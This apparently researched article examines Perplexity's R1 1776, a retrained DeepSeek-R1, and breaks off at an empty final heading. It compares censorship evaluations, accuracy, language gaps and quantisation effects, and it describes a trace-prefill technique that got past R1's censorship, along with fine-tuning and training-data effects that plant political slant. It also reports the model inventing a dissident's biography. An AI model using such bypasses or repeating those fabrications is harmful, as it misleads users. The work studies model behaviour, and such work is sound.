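# R1 1776: Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese censorship

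## DeepSeek-R1's censorship and how Perplexity retrained the model

R1 1776 is a large language model that the American search company Perplexity released on 18 February 2025. It is a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released the month before. DeepSeek-R1 avoids questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party censors, such as the status of Taiwan and the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Perplexity retrained it to answer them. In *R1 1776*, the model card that accompanies the download, Perplexity describes the model's information as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". These claims need separate tests, because a model may answer every question and still get names and dates wrong, or get its facts right but choose and word them to favour one political side.

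DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a question in writing before giving its final answer. A pair of markers separates this text, called the reasoning trace, from the answer. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what it writes. About 37 billion of them are active at any one time, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1*.

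DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone may download its parameters (also called weights), run them on their own machines and alter them. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, by the time *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on it. Because the weights were open, Perplexity could change the model without DeepSeek's help. It did so by post-training, which means training a finished model further to change how it behaves.

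The legal background to the censorship is China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Under these rules, a model's answers must be accurate, but they must also conform to "Core Socialist Values". If the two demands clash, the political one usually wins, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. The rules govern services for the public in China, but they also affect users abroad when a company trains a single model for every market.

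### Template answers and refusals

The most detailed study of R1's censorship, *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), examined the downloadable model. The researchers first listed sensitive topics using an archive of articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet. They then gathered questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more. They removed every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts.

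Removing the unsafe questions matters because ordinary safety refusals can look like political censorship. When the researchers tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese Communist Party topics, OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused around 83% of them. Many of those prompts were harmful requests that happened to be set in China.

R1's censored replies took two forms. The first was a template answer in the Chinese government's wording. When asked about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times, that the government opposed all separatism, and that the country would surely reunify under the party's leadership. The reply included none of the movement's history. The second form was a plain refusal. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 apologised, declined, and described itself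 as an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". In both forms, the reasoning trace was empty, with no text between its opening and closing markers.

Template answers made up 97.3% of the censored replies, and refusals made up the other 2.7%. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss nearly all of R1's censorship. These percentages don't measure how often R1 censors, because the researchers had picked prompts that it censored. To estimate frequency, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was two thirds, on the Great Leap Forward.

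Direct questions seem to trigger the censorship more than the subject matter does. When Naseh and colleagues asked R1 to summarise or translate the deleted Chinese articles, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they saw no censorship. They also got around the censorship of direct questions by starting the reasoning trace themselves with "Okay, the user is asking", a common opening in R1's traces on harmless questions, and repeating the phrase if the model still wrote no trace. R1 then produced a trace and a full answer for 97.86% of the prompts it had previously censored. So the model could already discuss most of these subjects, but its training had apparently added a shortcut that skipped the reasoning and went straight to a stock reply.

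DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, gave a template answer or a refusal to about 13% of the same prompts. The gap suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship while turning its base model into R1. But some of the gap arises because the prompts were selected for being censored by R1, which makes any other model look less censored on them.

### Censorship in the weights and on the website

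A developer's website may add a second layer of censorship to a model. Naseh and colleagues found that the web versions of Chinese models censored many prompts that the downloaded versions answered. The difference was largest for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Run locally, it clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, while its official website was much stricter. Outsiders cannot inspect these website filters. Downloading the weights avoids the filters, but not any censorship trained into the parameters.

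R1 has both layers, on this account. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Relative Bias*, obtained a result that points the other way. They put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to two copies of R1: the one that DeepSeek runs, and one on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. Six other models, mostly from Western developers, answered the same questions. The researchers then measured how far each model's answers departed from those of the rest, and did so in two ways:

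- An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content, processed every answer. The researchers averaged the distance between one model's answer and the other models' answers to the same question.
- Two model judges, that is, language models that grade other models' answers, scored each answer from 1 (neutral or direct) to 10 (strongly biased, evasive or censored). The researchers compared each model's score with the average of the others.

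On both measures, DeepSeek's own copy of R1 stood out from the other models in every category of question, but Amazon's copy did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about American politics.

This is hard to reconcile with censorship in the weights, since a template answer about Taiwan should differ greatly from what the Western models write, whoever hosts R1. Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute the difference to alignment, meaning training or controls that steer a model's behaviour, but they could see only the two copies' answers, not what produced them. Their result conflicts with some 10,000 censored replies that Naseh and colleagues collected from the released model, and with Perplexity's own test, in which the original R1 censored its answers to about 85% of sensitive questions.

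More likely, the way a host runs the model changes how often the censorship appears. A few words at the start of the trace are enough to get the model to answer most censored questions, so a host whose software always starts the trace for the model could remove much of the censorship without changing the weights. Neither team tested this explanation, but if it is right, any comparison between R1 1776 and "the original R1" depends partly on who hosted the original and how.

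### Perplexity's retraining

Perplexity described its procedure in a blog post, and Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduced the main steps. The company first had human experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor. According to China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), the experts analysed the model so that the company could address its pro-government biases.

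Perplexity used the list of topics to develop a multilingual classifier, a program that estimates how likely a text is to concern one of them. The company ran the classifier on user prompts and kept those flagged with high confidence. It included only prompts that users had explicitly agreed to let it train on, and it removed any that contained personal information. This left about 40,000 prompts in several languages.

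Accounts differ on what these prompts had in common. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes them as prompts that had already drawn censored replies. Perplexity says they triggered the classifier, and *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* likewise describes a tool that detects text on the listed topics. Perplexity's version is more reliable, and it implies that a question could enter the training set because of its subject, whether or not R1 had ever censored it.

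Perplexity next paired each prompt with a factual answer, preceded by a reasoning trace that resembled R1's usual ones. It then trained DeepSeek-R1 on the pairs with NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training large models, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release*. This kind of training compares the model's predictions with the example text, one word or word fragment at a time, and adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable. With enough examples, the model learns to follow the pattern in the new data instead of leaving the trace empty and reciting a stock paragraph.

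The Decoder reports that Perplexity considered collecting accurate, well-reasoned answers one of its biggest challenges. Factual text about Tiananmen Square or Xi Jinping is easy to find outside China, but encyclopaedias and news articles do not include reasoning traces that lead up to the facts. R1 was the obvious source of traces in its own style, but it normally left the trace empty on these questions.

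Perplexity could hardly have trained R1 on answers without reasoning traces instead. Naseh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with a few of R1's censored replies about Taiwan, each with an empty trace. Thirty such replies were enough to make the model censor its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. As the number of these replies rose, the model also more often skipped the trace when answering questions in biology, chemistry and physics, although its scores on three mathematics and science benchmarks barely changed. The experiment is only an analogy, because it added censorship rather than removing it and used a far smaller model. Still, if 30 examples without traces can teach a model to skip its reasoning on unrelated subjects, 40,000 might have damaged the reasoning ability that people wanted R1 for.

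### What Perplexity did not disclose

The largest gap in the public record is the origin of the answers and traces. The Decoder points out that Perplexity has not disclosed their exact sources. Perplexity's staff or outside contractors may have written them, or another language model may have generated them for people to check. Perplexity could also have obtained them from R1 with a trick like the one above. AI News' *Perplexity Releases R1-1776* mentions "expert-verified completions", but this is weak evidence that experts reviewed the answers, because the other reports do not support it and the article's author acknowledges ChatGPT's help in writing it.

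Who wrote the 40,000 answers matters because this kind of training teaches a model to reproduce its examples, including their mistakes and choice of emphasis. If another language model or a small group of people wrote them, their errors and political leanings could have passed into R1 1776, even if the retraining removed the old censorship.

Perplexity did not publish the training data with the model, so outsiders can test how R1 1776 behaves but cannot check what it was trained on. On the model's Hugging Face discussion pages, deh40 asked the company in *Perplexity should open source the dataset used for fine-tuning* to release the data so that the public could judge whether it was unbiased. Jefeng made a similar request in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?* The model card and the press reports do not include the list of 300 topics, the experts' names or the split of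 the prompts by language. They also do not mention whether Perplexity mixed in ordinary mathematics or coding problems to protect the model's other skills.

### One question before and after

Perplexity's main example was the question of how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. Nvidia designs the chips that most large AI models run on and depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. This is an ordinary question for an investor, and it shows how political censorship can spoil answers on other subjects, such as finance.

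AI News prints at length the original R1's reply, which combined a template answer with a refusal. The reply opened with the One-China principle and denied that there was any issue of Taiwanese independence. It then declined to comment on share prices, saying that an AI assistant was in no position to do so, and gave investors no information about Nvidia. It ended by predicting that peaceful reunification under the party's leadership would benefit the whole region's economy.

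R1 1776 answered that TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors, so a blockade, sanctions or damage to its factories would cut Nvidia's supply of chips. It added that moving production elsewhere would take years, and that 20% of Nvidia's revenue was tied to China, which "might retaliate against U.S. firms like Nvidia through export bans, tariffs, or cyberattacks". It concluded that Nvidia's shares would probably fall steeply in the short term, and that the longer-term effect would depend on how the conflict developed.

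The example shows convincingly that the model now answers, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are accurate. The reply contains several precise figures. OpenRouter's *R1 1776* notes that the model works without web search, so the figures came from its training and a reader would have to check them elsewhere. Whether the reply is politically slanted is open to argument. A part labeled as a Western perspective stated that democratic nations broadly support Taiwan's right to self-determination, and readers in Taipei and Beijing would probably disagree about whether that is neutral background.

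Perplexity also chose the Nvidia example itself. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, listed the question in a LinkedIn post with two simpler ones, about China's form of government and who Xi Jinping is. In *Perplexity claims to have purged Chinese censorship and propaganda*, Keegan quoted the post and cautioned that there was no way to know exactly what other information the model might still present from the Chinese Communist Party's point of view.

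### The release and the smaller version

Perplexity named the model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence and put its weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Developers could also pay to use it through Sonar, Perplexity's programming interface. This was the practical option for most people, because the published version stores each of its 671 billion parameters in 16 bits and takes up roughly 1.3 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Others soon posted quantised copies, which use fewer bits per parameter and therefore need less memory.

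Perplexity also released a smaller model under the same licence, here called R1 1776-70B, with about 70 billion parameters. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, it is based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a distilled model, meaning one trained to imitate the outputs of a larger model. DeepSeek made that model by training Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on text that R1 produced. Because R1 1776-70B and R1 1776 started from different models, test results for one may not hold for the other.

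It is unclear how much the smaller model censored before retraining. Perplexity gives the Llama-based model a "China Censorship" score of 80.53 before retraining and 0.2 after. Naseh and colleagues tested the same model before retraining on 10,030 prompts, all of which R1 had censored, and found censorship in just 0.15% of its replies. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Perplexity counted evasive and "overly sanitized" replies, while Naseh and colleagues looked for template answers and refusals. But the gap is very large for definitions alone to explain, and the model card doesn't include the questions or grading instructions needed to resolve it.

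## Comparisons on fixed sets of questions

### Perplexity's own evaluation

Perplexity tested the full-sized R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples about censored subjects, in several languages. Human annotators and model judges assessed how likely each model was to evade a question or give what Perplexity called an "overly sanitized" reply. They rated none of R1 1776's replies as censored, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. The original R1 censored about 85% of the questions and DeepSeek-V3 about 73%. Of the American models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored about 5%, OpenAI's o3-mini about 1% and OpenAI's GPT-4o none.

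A few doubtful gradings could not explain the gap between 85% and zero. But Perplexity has not explained how it divided the grading between people and models, and it chose both the training topics and the test questions. If the questions came from the same 300 topics as the training data, a perfect score shows that the retraining worked on those topics, but not that it carried over to others. The test also measured only evasion, so a grader could mark a reply as uncensored without checking its facts.

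DeepSeek-V3's 73% is also far above the figure of about 13% that Naseh and colleagues found with their own questions and a narrower definition of censorship. Comparing models within one test is therefore safer than comparing percentages across tests.

Perplexity also checked whether the retraining had damaged the model's other abilities, using four public benchmarks:

- MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects.
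- DROP, which tests reading comprehension and often requires counting or arithmetic.
- MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.
- AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics exam for high-school students.

On the first three benchmarks, R1 1776 and the original scored within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. On AIME 2024, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and the original 80.96%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gap is about a third of a problem.

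In February 2025 an outside developer, sszymczyk, initially reported quite different results in *This model performs worse in complex problems compared to the DeepSeek R1*. The test used puzzles that list who is descended from whom and ask how two people are related. The models did equally well on puzzles with 8 or 16 people, but with 64 people R1 1776 scored 0.205 and the original scored 0.780. R1 1776's reasoning traces started normally, then lost their spaces, filled up with misspellings and became unreadable.

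Perplexity traced the problem to a fault in how its servers ran the model. A copy that the company had confirmed was working properly scored 0.775 on the 64-person puzzles. After the repair, sszymczyk repeated the test, reported the problem fixed and found almost no difference between the models on 128-person puzzles. This supports Perplexity's claim that the retrained model reasons about as well as the original, at least in English and on this kind of puzzle. None of these tests measures the accuracy of the model's answers about the history and politics it now discusses.

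### Accuracy compared with the original R1

Naseh and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the answers. They first put all 10,030 English prompts to R1 1776 through Perplexity's API. The model gave no template answers and no refusals, even after a full reasoning trace. Their definition of censorship was narrow, however, since the labelling instructions they used elsewhere in the study count partial answers and factual errors as uncensored.

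For the accuracy comparison, they drew 600 prompts from the set, with equal numbers from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. Each prompt had two answers, one from R1 1776 and one from the original R1, which was prompted so that it reasoned first. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, each picked the more accurate answer in every pair and gave a short reason. R1 1776 won 41.8% of the pairs with GPT-4.1 as judge and 37.5% with o3.

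These figures are shares of pairwise wins, not accuracy rates. R1 1776 could win 41.8% of the pairs if both models answered almost perfectly but the original was usually a little more precise, or if both made serious mistakes in every answer.

The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-4.1 had been equally likely to pick either model, R1 1776 would have won about 300 of the 600 pairs, with a standard error (the amount such a count typically varies by chance) of √(600 × ½ × ½), or about 12 wins. R1 1776 won 251 pairs, about four standard errors below 300. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. With o3 as judge, R1 1776 won 225 pairs, about six standard errors below 300.

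This calculation cannot rule out a biased judge, because a judge that consistently favours one model for a bad reason will produce a lopsided count however many pairs it compares. Bias is a concern here because the judge could apparently identify which company's model had written each answer. In the example that the paper prints, GPT-4.1's reasons refer to the answers as DeepSeek's and Perplexity's. The two judges also come from the same company and may share blind spots, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

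The judges may also have lacked the necessary knowledge. Many of the prompts concern obscure people and events, and *R1dacted* does not mention giving the judges any reference material. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on thousands of political claims and concluded that they need selected background material to check such claims reliably, even when they can reason and search the web.

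#### The false biography of Qin Yongmin

R1 1776 made checkable errors in its answer to a question about Qin Yongmin, a veteran dissident from Wuhan, and his influence on debate about intellectual freedom. It described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, gave the dates of his imprisonment as 1990 to 1999, and named him as a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy that Chinese dissidents published in December 2008.

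Qin was actually a 35-year-old former prisoner in the spring of 1989, not a student leader. He was born in 1953 and had worked at a Wuhan steel plant, according to Zhang's *Case 36 (1982)*, a biography from the Independent Chinese PEN Center. He went to prison in April 1981 for his part in an earlier democracy movement. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he was released in April 1989, as the Tiananmen demonstrations were growing.

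He also wasn't in prison for all of the 1990s. He married at the end of 1989, helped launch the Peace Charter manifesto in 1993, and then spent two years in a labour camp. Police arrested him again in November 1998, and a court sentenced him to 12 years. Zhang dates his release to November 2010 and Human Rights Watch's *China Free Veteran Democracy Activist* (2018) dates it to December 2012, so he was in prison when Charter 08 appeared by either account.

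Parts of the false biography resemble real events. R1 1776 gave the charge from Qin's 1982 conviction, counter-revolutionary propaganda and incitement, but attached it to the wrong years. It may also have confused the Peace Charter with Charter 08. Such errors are hard for a reader to notice because the answer is detailed and sounds right.

GPT-4.1 preferred the original R1's answer and correctly objected to R1 1776's claims about student leadership and Charter 08. It did not mention the false prison dates, and it credited the original R1 with correctly stating that Qin had signed Charter 08. But Qin was in prison when the first signatories signed it, and neither biography mentions him signing later. GPT-4.1 probably still chose the better answer, but it may have rewarded an error. This is also a single example that the researchers selected, so it does not show how often R1 1776 makes mistakes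 this serious.

#### What the comparison leaves open

Naseh and colleagues suggest that the retraining may have made the model less accurate. That is a reasonable reading of the results, but the comparison is with the answers the original R1 can give when it reasons first. Someone who simply asks the question usually gets a stock reply from R1, and R1 1776's answer is clearly more informative than that, even if it gets some facts wrong.

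The researchers also tested for political bias by having GPT-4.1 judge which model's answer was closer to that of o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model they treated as relatively unbiased on China. R1 1776's answer was closer in 30.2% of comparisons, which they took as a sign that it might still be biased.

This is weak evidence of political slant, because an answer may also be further from the reference if it is longer, covers different events or contains mistakes. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models, cautions that other reference models could yield different results. It is also disputed whether an American model can be a neutral standard on China.

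### Microsoft's rival model

Microsoft also retrained DeepSeek-R1 and tested its version, MAI-DS-R1, against both the original and R1 1776. GitHub (2025), Microsoft's software-sharing site, announced on 17 April 2025 that the model was generally available there. According to Microsoft's model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, the training data consisted of about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from a dataset called Tulu 3. Microsoft used DeepSeek-R1 itself to generate the reasoning traces and answers, but the card does not explain how the company got the model to answer questions it normally censored.

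The main test used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 censors. Microsoft also ran general benchmarks and a set of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test. The table shows selected results.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
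| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The two retrained models answered sensitive prompts at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points, or about seven prompts out of 3,300. Microsoft wrote in the card's summary that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples", but the results table shows that it meant "unblocked".

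The relevance scores differ much more. Microsoft designed this measure to catch replies that contain no censorship but fail to address the question, which a count of refusals would miss. R1 1776's lower score suggests that it more often strayed from the question or answered only part of it. The measure does not assess accuracy, so a false biography of Qin Yongmin could still count as relevant to a question about him.

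The relevance score is also hard to interpret because it is an internal Microsoft measure, and the card does not include the grading instructions or identify the graders. The original R1 scored 1.68 out of a maximum of 4, but it answered only 30.7% of the prompts. If the average covered every prompt and censored replies scored zero, R1 could not have scored above 1.23. Either the graders gave censored replies some credit or the average left some of them out.

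MAI-DS-R1's advantage over R1 1776 on harmful requests is far too large to be luck. It is also unsurprising, since Microsoft trained its model on 110,000 safety examples, while Perplexity's stated aim was to remove political censorship. Comparing R1 1776 with the original DeepSeek-R1 is more relevant to Perplexity's method. R1 1776 fulfilled 48.1% of the harmful requests and the original fulfilled 44.1%, a difference of about 13 requests out of 320, which chance could easily produce. The comparison therefore gives little sign that removing the political censorship made the model much more willing to help with harmful requests.

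The result on Chinese-language mathematics is more troubling for Perplexity. The MGSM benchmark contains 250 school-level word problems translated into several languages. R1 1776 solved about 21 fewer of the Chinese problems than the original model, while its English score barely changed. The Chinese gap is roughly two and a half standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if this were the only benchmark. But Microsoft reported 21 scores for each model, and the largest gap among that many will sometimes be due to chance. The drop is best treated as a warning that the retraining may have weakened the model in Chinese, a loss that Perplexity's four benchmarks would probably not have revealed.

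Microsoft was promoting a competing model, MAI-DS-R1, and it chose the sensitive prompts and devised the relevance measure. The prompts may also have resembled Microsoft's training data more closely than they resembled Perplexity's. The results that don't favor its model are therefore the most persuasive. Microsoft reported that R1 1776 answered as many sensitive prompts as MAI-DS-R1, tied with it on AIME 2024 and narrowly beat it on a general mathematics benchmark. These results largely support Perplexity's claims about censorship and about reasoning in English.

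### Refusal rates and accuracy

All three evaluations found that R1 1776 answers nearly every question that the original R1 tends to censor. Naseh and colleagues provide the most precise figure. They found no censorship in 10,030 prompts, so the true rate is very probably below 0.03% for similar questions asked in the same way. Microsoft's figure of 99.1% implies that about 30 prompts went unanswered, perhaps because its test covered 11 languages or used a broader definition of censorship.

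A low refusal rate is poor evidence of accuracy because a model can achieve it by inventing answers. The false account of Qin's life counts as a success on a test for refusals, and a long answer that repeated Chinese government propaganda without using one of the stock replies would too.

Answering more questions can increase the number of false statements a model makes. If a model answers 15 of 100 questions with 90% accuracy, it gives one or two wrong answers. If retraining leads it to answer all 100 at the same accuracy, it gives 10 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Most users would welcome the change, but they would see more errors, and accuracy might fall if the model knew little about the people and events in the newly answered questions.

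None of the three evaluations measured how often R1 1776's answers are correct. That would require experts to check individual claims against independent sources, as one can for Qin's prison dates. Naseh and colleagues came closest, and their comparison gives some reason to think R1 1776 is less accurate than the original R1 can be when it reasons before answering.

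## Tests in Chinese and of the model as users received it

The 10,030-prompt test was in English, and Microsoft pooled 11 languages into one figure, so neither result shows how R1 1776 behaves in Chinese. In March 2025 the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tried the version Perplexity offered for free. The model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than the original R1 in English, but its answers in Chinese had hardly changed.

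When the researchers asked about Taiwan in Chinese, the model replied that the island had been "an inalienable part of China since ancient times", which closely matches the original R1's template answer. When asked about human rights abuses in Xinjiang, it replied that the Chinese government had done an excellent job and that foreign forces were making false accusations to interfere in China's affairs. China's foreign ministry often uses the same wording.

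The China Media Project also tested a copy of R1 that Nvidia hosted, apparently without retraining it. That copy repeated the state's framing of both subjects, so R1 1776's better answers in English probably came from Perplexity's retraining. Because the researchers did not report how many questions they asked, their test shows that R1 1776 could still repeat the official line in Chinese but does not show how often it did.

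A developer known as xlr8harder ran a more systematic test, which TechCrunch reported on 20 March 2025. The developer gave several models 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, and R1 1776 refused many of them when they were written in Chinese. Fifty requests are enough to show a large difference between languages but not a small one, because the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points if a model refuses half of them.

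These results seem to conflict with Microsoft's finding that R1 1776 answered 99.1% of sensitive prompts. Part of the difference may be that Microsoft counted responses that repeated Beijing's position as answers, such as a paragraph praising its record in Xinjiang. That cannot explain the refusals in xlr8harder's test, however. If Chinese was one of Microsoft's 11 languages and each language had an equal share of the prompts, R1 1776 would have answered about 90% of the Chinese prompts even if every unanswered prompt was in Chinese. The two tests probably used quite different requests, or different copies of the model.

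### Whether censored Chinese text explains the gap

xlr8harder suggested that the retraining had failed to carry over from one language to another. On this view, a model that learns to discuss Tiananmen Square mostly from English examples may not do the same in Chinese, because censors have removed much of the frank discussion from the Chinese text it learned from. How well this fits R1 1776 depends partly on how many of Perplexity's 40,000 training prompts were in Chinese, which the company has not disclosed.

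There is good evidence that the Chinese state influences the text that models learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They found long passages matching news articles the state had scripted or distributed in 3.1 million documents. This was 1.64% of the total, and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the collection through other websites.

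Waight and colleagues then tested how such text affects a model. They further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data included relatively little Chinese, on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. After 64,000 state-scripted articles, the model's answer changed from describing China as autocratic to describing it as a democratic country and not an autocracy.

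The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share written characters with it, such as Japanese. This supports the idea that political training carries over unevenly between languages. After training each model on the extra Chinese text, the researchers gave it standard post-training in English, and the slant in its Chinese answers remained. Unlike Perplexity's, this post-training did not target Chinese politics, so the comparison with R1 1776 is loose.

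Commercial models from American companies also favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the language of each prompt. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions that did not concern China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time.

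The team later repeated the comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to *Model Audit*, the web page with the results, all nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A small gap between the languages does not show that a model is neutral. DeepSeek V4 Pro's gap was fairly small, with the Chinese answer more favourable in 59% of comparisons, because its English answers already strongly favoured the government.

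Since models from OpenAI and Anthropic show this gap, R1 1776 might show it too, even if Perplexity had removed all the censorship that DeepSeek added. But the American models' slant is much milder than refusing to answer, and refusals seem to depend more on who made the model.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, the refusal rate was about 10% for ChatGLM, 32% for Ernie Bot, 36% for DeepSeek and 60% for BaiChuan. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

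Pan and Xu separately examined 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that China allows people to discuss. The gap between Chinese and American models was much narrower on these, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply less capable. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Still, the American models had presumably learned from some of the same censored Chinese text but hardly refused anything.

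The refusals that xlr8harder found therefore look more like a remnant of DeepSeek's own training than a side effect of censored web text. Naseh and colleagues provide some support for this. They had GPT-4o translate their prompts and found that the original R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The English rate was 100% by design, but the prompts were not selected for being censored in Chinese, so the nearly equal Chinese rate suggests that the original censorship was at least as strong in Chinese as in English. Perplexity may have had more of it to remove in Chinese.

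#### Refusals and political slant

Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" in short replies. This method would usually miss a template answer about Taiwan, so their refusal rates are weak evidence of how often models repeat propaganda. They also found that about 22% of DeepSeek's replies in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

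Pan and Xu's comparison between languages is also flawed because some of the paired questions differ in wording. One English question in their published list refers to Taiwan, while its Chinese counterpart refers to the Republic of China, the official name of the state governed from Taipei. A model might respond differently to the two names even within the same language.

Language seems to matter more for political slant than for refusals. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) gave four models 36,000 writing tasks each, half in English and half in Chinese, on 60 political issues. On issues concerning China, 10.9% of DeepSeek-V3's English replies were entirely favourable, compared with 30.2% of its Chinese replies. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rose from 6.0% to 22.1%. DeepSeek-V3's refusals rose much less, from 0.5% to 3.7%. Across all 60 issues, changing the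 language shifted the mix of favourable, neutral and critical replies slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did.

Comparing answers in simplified and traditional Chinese helps separate the effects of censorship from those of the language. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones and have had much freer media. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's answers could differ between the scripts, for example when a user asked about the Uyghurs. Since the language is largely the same in both, the source of the training text probably explains such differences.

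Not every test finds a gap between languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, in which questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same refusals and official answers as questions in Mandarin. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that when the China Media Project asked Alibaba's Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a threat to national security, the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely than the Chinese one. Both tests involved Chinese companies' own models, whose developers may have trained them to follow the official line in several languages.

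Censored training text could thus explain a mild pro-government slant in R1 1776's Chinese answers, but it is a weaker explanation for outright refusals or for a reply about Taiwan that repeats the original R1's stock wording.

### Refusals in the 8-bit version

Another possible cause is the way Perplexity ran the model. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) developed an automated search that gets a model to name sensitive topics and then checks whether it refuses requests about them. They applied it to two copies of R1 1776-70B, the smaller model based on Llama, one with 16 bits per parameter and the other quantised to 8 bits.

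The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit copy refused none. The ten groups included human rights, the Covid-19 pandemic, China's political system, and a group covering Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. Rager and colleagues counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of the test requests about it, so the results don't show how often each copy refused overall. The difference between the copies was sharp in both English and Chinese.

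In one example, the researchers asked for an explanation of Tiananmen Square in 1989. The 8-bit copy left its reasoning trace empty and apologised that it could not answer, in the same words as the original R1. The 16-bit copy reasoned about the question and described pro-democracy demonstrations led mainly by students, workers and intellectuals.

Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship through Perplexity's API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to them that the public API was running a quantised version. This version censored substantially more than the unquantised one the company had evaluated during development. The problem was gone by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after the release.

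For at least part of that time, then, Perplexity's customers were using a more censored model than the one the company had tested. Rager and colleagues do not specify whether the API served the full R1 1776 or the 70-billion-parameter version. If it was the full model, their comparison of the two smaller copies is only indirect evidence about what went wrong.

The China Media Project and xlr8harder both reported their results before 8 April, so they may have tested a quantised copy. This could explain the refusals xlr8harder found. It fits the China Media Project's results less well, because the 8-bit copy that Rager and colleagues examined refused in English too, while the China Media Project got better answers from the free version in English than in Chinese. The search of the 16-bit copy was mainly for refusals, so its Chinese answers may still have contained propaganda.

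### How rounding could undo retraining

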